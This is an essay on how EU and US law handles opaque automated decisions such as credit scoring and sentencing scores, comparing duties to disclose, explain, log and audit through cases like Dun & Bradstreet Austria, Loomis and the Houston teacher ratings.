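The proposal never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it foresaw no agreement, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement followed a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI. But according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*,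 the Parliament's committee on the internal market had already considered the proposal premature and unnecessary.

### A refused phone contract

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), ruling that it does.

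The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain its assessment. The firm replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

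An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the firm had done enough. The customer went to court again. An expert appointed by the new court thought the firm should give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm should give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

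The Court of Justice said the customer has a right to know the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company must explain the calculation even when it is complex. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

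The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. It does not allow a general rule that trade secrets come first, like the one in Austrian law. The Vienna court had used the term "black box" for this proposed remedy, in which only the officials would see the disputed material. The Court of Justice adopted the procedure without using the term.

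Under an earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA in 2023, a credit agency cannot avoid its duties by saying that its customer makes the decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score counts as an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could claim that it only calculates scores, while a phone company that uses them could reply that it doesn't know how they are calculated.

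A company can follow the suggestion about different data even for a neural network, by running the model again on altered data. But this does not necessarily reveal the principles the model applied, and it lets the company choose which answer to give. The bank in the nurse's case refused her because its network responded to the combination of a new job and a certain district. It could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her after a year in her job, or that it would have accepted her at an address in the next district. If it mentioned only the job, it would hide its use of the address. An application with ten details, each with one alternative, can be changed in 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, ways. The ruling does not settle which changes a company has to report when several would have altered the decision.

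### Logs, instructions and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles deal directly with opacity, each for a different group of people.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, which is supposed to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Like a flight recorder, a log can show what happened without showing why. A bank's log might contain the time of an application, the details a teller entered, the version of the model and the score. Someone could use it to discover a wrong date of birth or an outdated version, but not to learn why the correct version gives less credit to people from one district.

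Article 13 requires vendors to give the businesses that use their systems, such as a bank that has bought a model, enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The vendor must describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A doctor who learns from this information that a program was never tested on children knows not to rely on it for them, even if nobody can explain its calculations. The vendor has no duty to the patient under this article.

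The patient or loan applicant has to rely on Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it is unclear how much the explanation must include. A bank could tell an applicant that the network put her risk of default at 31 per cent, that the bank's limit is 20 per cent, and that the loan officer followed the score. This would accurately describe the system's role without explaining how the network arrived at 31 per cent.

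None of the three articles uses the black box metaphor, and none requires anyone to work out how a network computes its answers. They also leave companies some room to keep secrets. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) notes that Article 78 lets authorities request only "strictly necessary" data, a standard the Act does not define. Tran expects companies to claim trade secrecy to block or delay these requests.

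Banks and vendors do not yet have to comply with most of these duties. Most of the European Union's *EU AI Act* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators changed the timetable in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the main rules, including Articles 12 and 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's third annex. They apply from August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover.

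Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to keep its original date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. An applicant could argue that she has had a right to an explanation since August 2026, and a bank could reply that no system will be legally high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or legislator resolves this, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

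### Defective software

The Commission had proposed its failed liability law together with a revision of the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes that legislators adopted the revision in October 2024. The revised directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it expressly counts software as a product.

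Suppose a hospital program gives a patient too high a dose of chemotherapy. She must normally prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under the revised directive, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the program was defective. Even if the manufacturer cooperates, the network may be too complex for her to prove her case. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and she has shown that what she claims is likely. She might show, for example, that the program also gave dangerous doses to several other patients with the same kidney disorder. The manufacturer can then try to disprove the presumption.

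This rule addresses opacity caused by either secrecy or scale. Disclosure helps the claimant if the manufacturer knows about a fault and has not revealed it, and the presumption helps if the manufacturer's engineers cannot find the fault either. The rule depends on the word "complexity", which describes the claimant's difficulty more precisely than "black box" would, because she may have access to all the model's weights and still be unable to prove anything.

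EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their national laws, and it covers products that go on sale or into use after that date. If a country is late, victims there may have to use the old rules, because they generally cannot rely on a directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and loss of data, and does not cover a bank's refusal to lend.

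### Secret scores in American courts

The best-known American ruling on an opaque score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed his answers.

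The court rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that he could check the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the score had not determined his sentence. It also required that judges receive a written warning with any such score in the future. The warning mentions that the company keeps the weights secret and that some studies have raised concerns about the treatment of minority offenders.

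A defendant who can check the answers used to calculate his score can catch a clerk's error, such as three prior offences entered instead of one, but he cannot tell from them whether the formula gives prior offences too much weight. A judge who is warned that the formula is secret knows to be careful but still cannot tell how far the score is wrong.

The Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared pupils' test results with the results it predicted for them. Teachers could lose their jobs because of their ratings. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the scores. The district also said it could not correct one teacher's score without paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no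 meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

The Houston judge let SAS keep its method secret. He thought the proper remedy for a public employer's unfair use of a secret formula was to end the use. That remedy is a useful alternative to opening the box, and it would work equally well for a network that nobody understands. The two courts agreed that people need some way to check a score, but they differed on how much checking was enough, partly because the Wisconsin judges treated the score as one factor among several.

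### Reasons for refused credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can obtain a statement of the specific reasons for a refusal. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender cannot simply give "you failed to reach the required score" as the reason. The lender has to name the factors that mattered most, even if the applicant cannot see what one of them, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan.

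The duty is narrower than it sounds, because official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or how it affected the score. The nurse's bank could list "length of employment" and "place of residence" without telling her that only the combination counted against her. The Court of Justice's suggestion would be more useful to her, because she would learn what could have changed the result.

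In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, issued a circular on lenders that use complex algorithms, "sometimes referred to as uninterpretable or 'black-box' models". It concluded that a lender may not use such a model if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit or taking other adverse action. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The bureau withdrew a large batch of its guidance in May 2025, but a lender's duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, not from any circular.

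The circular came closer than the other rules to requiring an understandable model. This requirement followed from the older duty to give true reasons and had little to do with the phrase "black-box". A lender that cannot find out which factors mattered most has to change the model. But it needs to know only the main reasons for each refusal, not how the network computes a score.

### Laws on frontier models

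The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois regulate the most powerful general AI systems through disclosure or audits. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and inform the state of serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

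Neither the California nor the New York law requires developers to understand how their models work. A developer can comply by describing its tests, their results and its safety measures, while admitting that nobody can explain most of the model's answers. This is probably unavoidable for now. As of late 2026, no company could fully explain a leading language model, so a law requiring it would amount to a ban.

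These laws use a metaphor, the word "frontier". Maas notes that it suggests novelty, danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild territory without rules. The legal definition does not depend on these associations. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and would cover the same models if it called them something else. The compute threshold is a greater risk than the word, because the law will miss equally dangerous models if developers learn to build them with fewer calculations. Maas cites the precedent of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which used thresholds that allowed far too little for change in computing.

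### The four demands compared

Abiri, who studies how people come to accept the authority of AI systems, distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by trade secrecy. In his view, the two differ in law but have similar effects, because both prevent people from seeing the reasons for a decision. That is true for the person affected, but legislators still have to distinguish the two kinds of opacity because they require different remedies.

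| Demand | If a company keeps secrets | If people lack training | If the model is too complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Ends the secrecy | Helps only with an expert | Gives researchers material to study |
| Explain | Can give reasons without the formula | Helps if the language is plain | Works for narrow questions |
| Log | Helps those who may see the log | Helps only with an expert | Shows what happened in one case, not why |
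| Test or audit | Lets auditors check in confidence | Replaces the person's skill with an auditor's | Measures results without explaining them |

Disclosure is the natural remedy for COMPAS and the Houston scores, but it achieves much less with a large neural network. The Court of Justice recognised this when it refused to accept a formula as an explanation, although the Vienna expert was also right that a customer cannot check the arithmetic without the formula. A good rule might require a plain explanation for the customer and the formula for a court's expert.

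Logs and tests help find different faults. If a teller types the wrong date of birth, the mistake will appear in the log, but testing the model won't uncover it, because the model works correctly on the date it receives. If the model is biased against one district, every log entry may look normal. An auditor could find the bias by taking 1,000 real applications and changing only the address. If moving the applicants out of the district turns 150 refusals into approvals and no approvals into refusals, she has shown that the address affects the outcome for at least 15 per cent of these applicants, without needing to understand how the model works internally. She still won't know whether the model is unfair in ways she didn't test.

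None of the four demands alone ensures that someone takes responsibility. Rystrøm and colleagues treat responsibility as a separate public value. In their account, citizens should be able to inspect how officials use their authority, affected people should receive reasons, and an identifiable person or body should answer for the result. A public agency could publish its model's weights, explain each refusal and keep perfect logs while it and its vendor blamed each other for the refusals. The SCHUFA ruling helps because it identifies a responsible company, although the score remains as opaque as before.

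Tran argues that regulators should rely more on institutions, such as independent audits, certificates and appeal procedures, and less on explanations of the model. He compares this to how regulators approve medicines based on trials and continue to monitor them. The comparison supports testing what a system does more than certifying that a company followed its own safety procedure, because a drug company could keep excellent records and still have an ineffective drug.

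### Explanations that only sound right

The most serious objection to a legal duty to explain is that it may reward companies for giving plausible explanations, even if they are inaccurate. Tran describes many after-the-fact explanations as "plausible rationalizations" that sound like the reasons people expect, and notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A bank that can choose between several methods may prefer the one that makes its decisions look most reasonable. A law that penalizes companies for giving no explanation, but doesn't require anyone to check the explanations they give, would encourage this.

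The Austrian case shows that customers can receive false explanations even when no neural network is involved. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain facts equal weight, and sent her a score that would have justified giving her the contract. She had reason to doubt this account only because she knew she had been refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union required an explanation of what the firm had "actually applied", but a customer who receives a false explanation usually cannot tell that it is false.

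Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the main reason to keep the duty to explain decisions, which is that people subject to someone's power are owed reasons they can understand and dispute. He cites research which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give them an explanation and a hearing. An accurate decision without a reason still looks arbitrary to the person it affects. Where nobody can explain individual outputs, Abiri proposes that institutions instead publish what their systems are supposed to do and must not do, send people short, plain-language letters about important decisions, and let them ask for a second review.

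This explains why reasons matter but does not fully answer the objection. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe an authority is rightful, and a convincing falsehood can also produce that belief. The nurse might accept the bank's refusal because its letter sounded fair, and never challenge its use of her address. She would be worse off than if the bank had admitted that it had no explanation, because then she would have known to ask for a review. People are owed true reasons, so somebody has to check that the reasons they are given are true.

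The most useful explanations in law are specific enough to test. If a bank tells an applicant "We would have approved you after 12 months in your job", a regulator can check this by rerunning the application with that change, whereas "We considered your overall financial profile" could accompany any decision. Suppose the regulator picks 200 refusal letters at random and reruns each application with the change that the letter describes. If the model still refuses 30 of them, about 15 per cent of the bank's explanations are false. The regulator can also change other details, such as the applicant's address, to find out whether the true explanations left something out. These tests don't require an understanding of how the network works, but they do require the original applications and the version of the model that the bank used at the time. A duty to explain is therefore much easier to enforce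 when the bank also has to keep logs.
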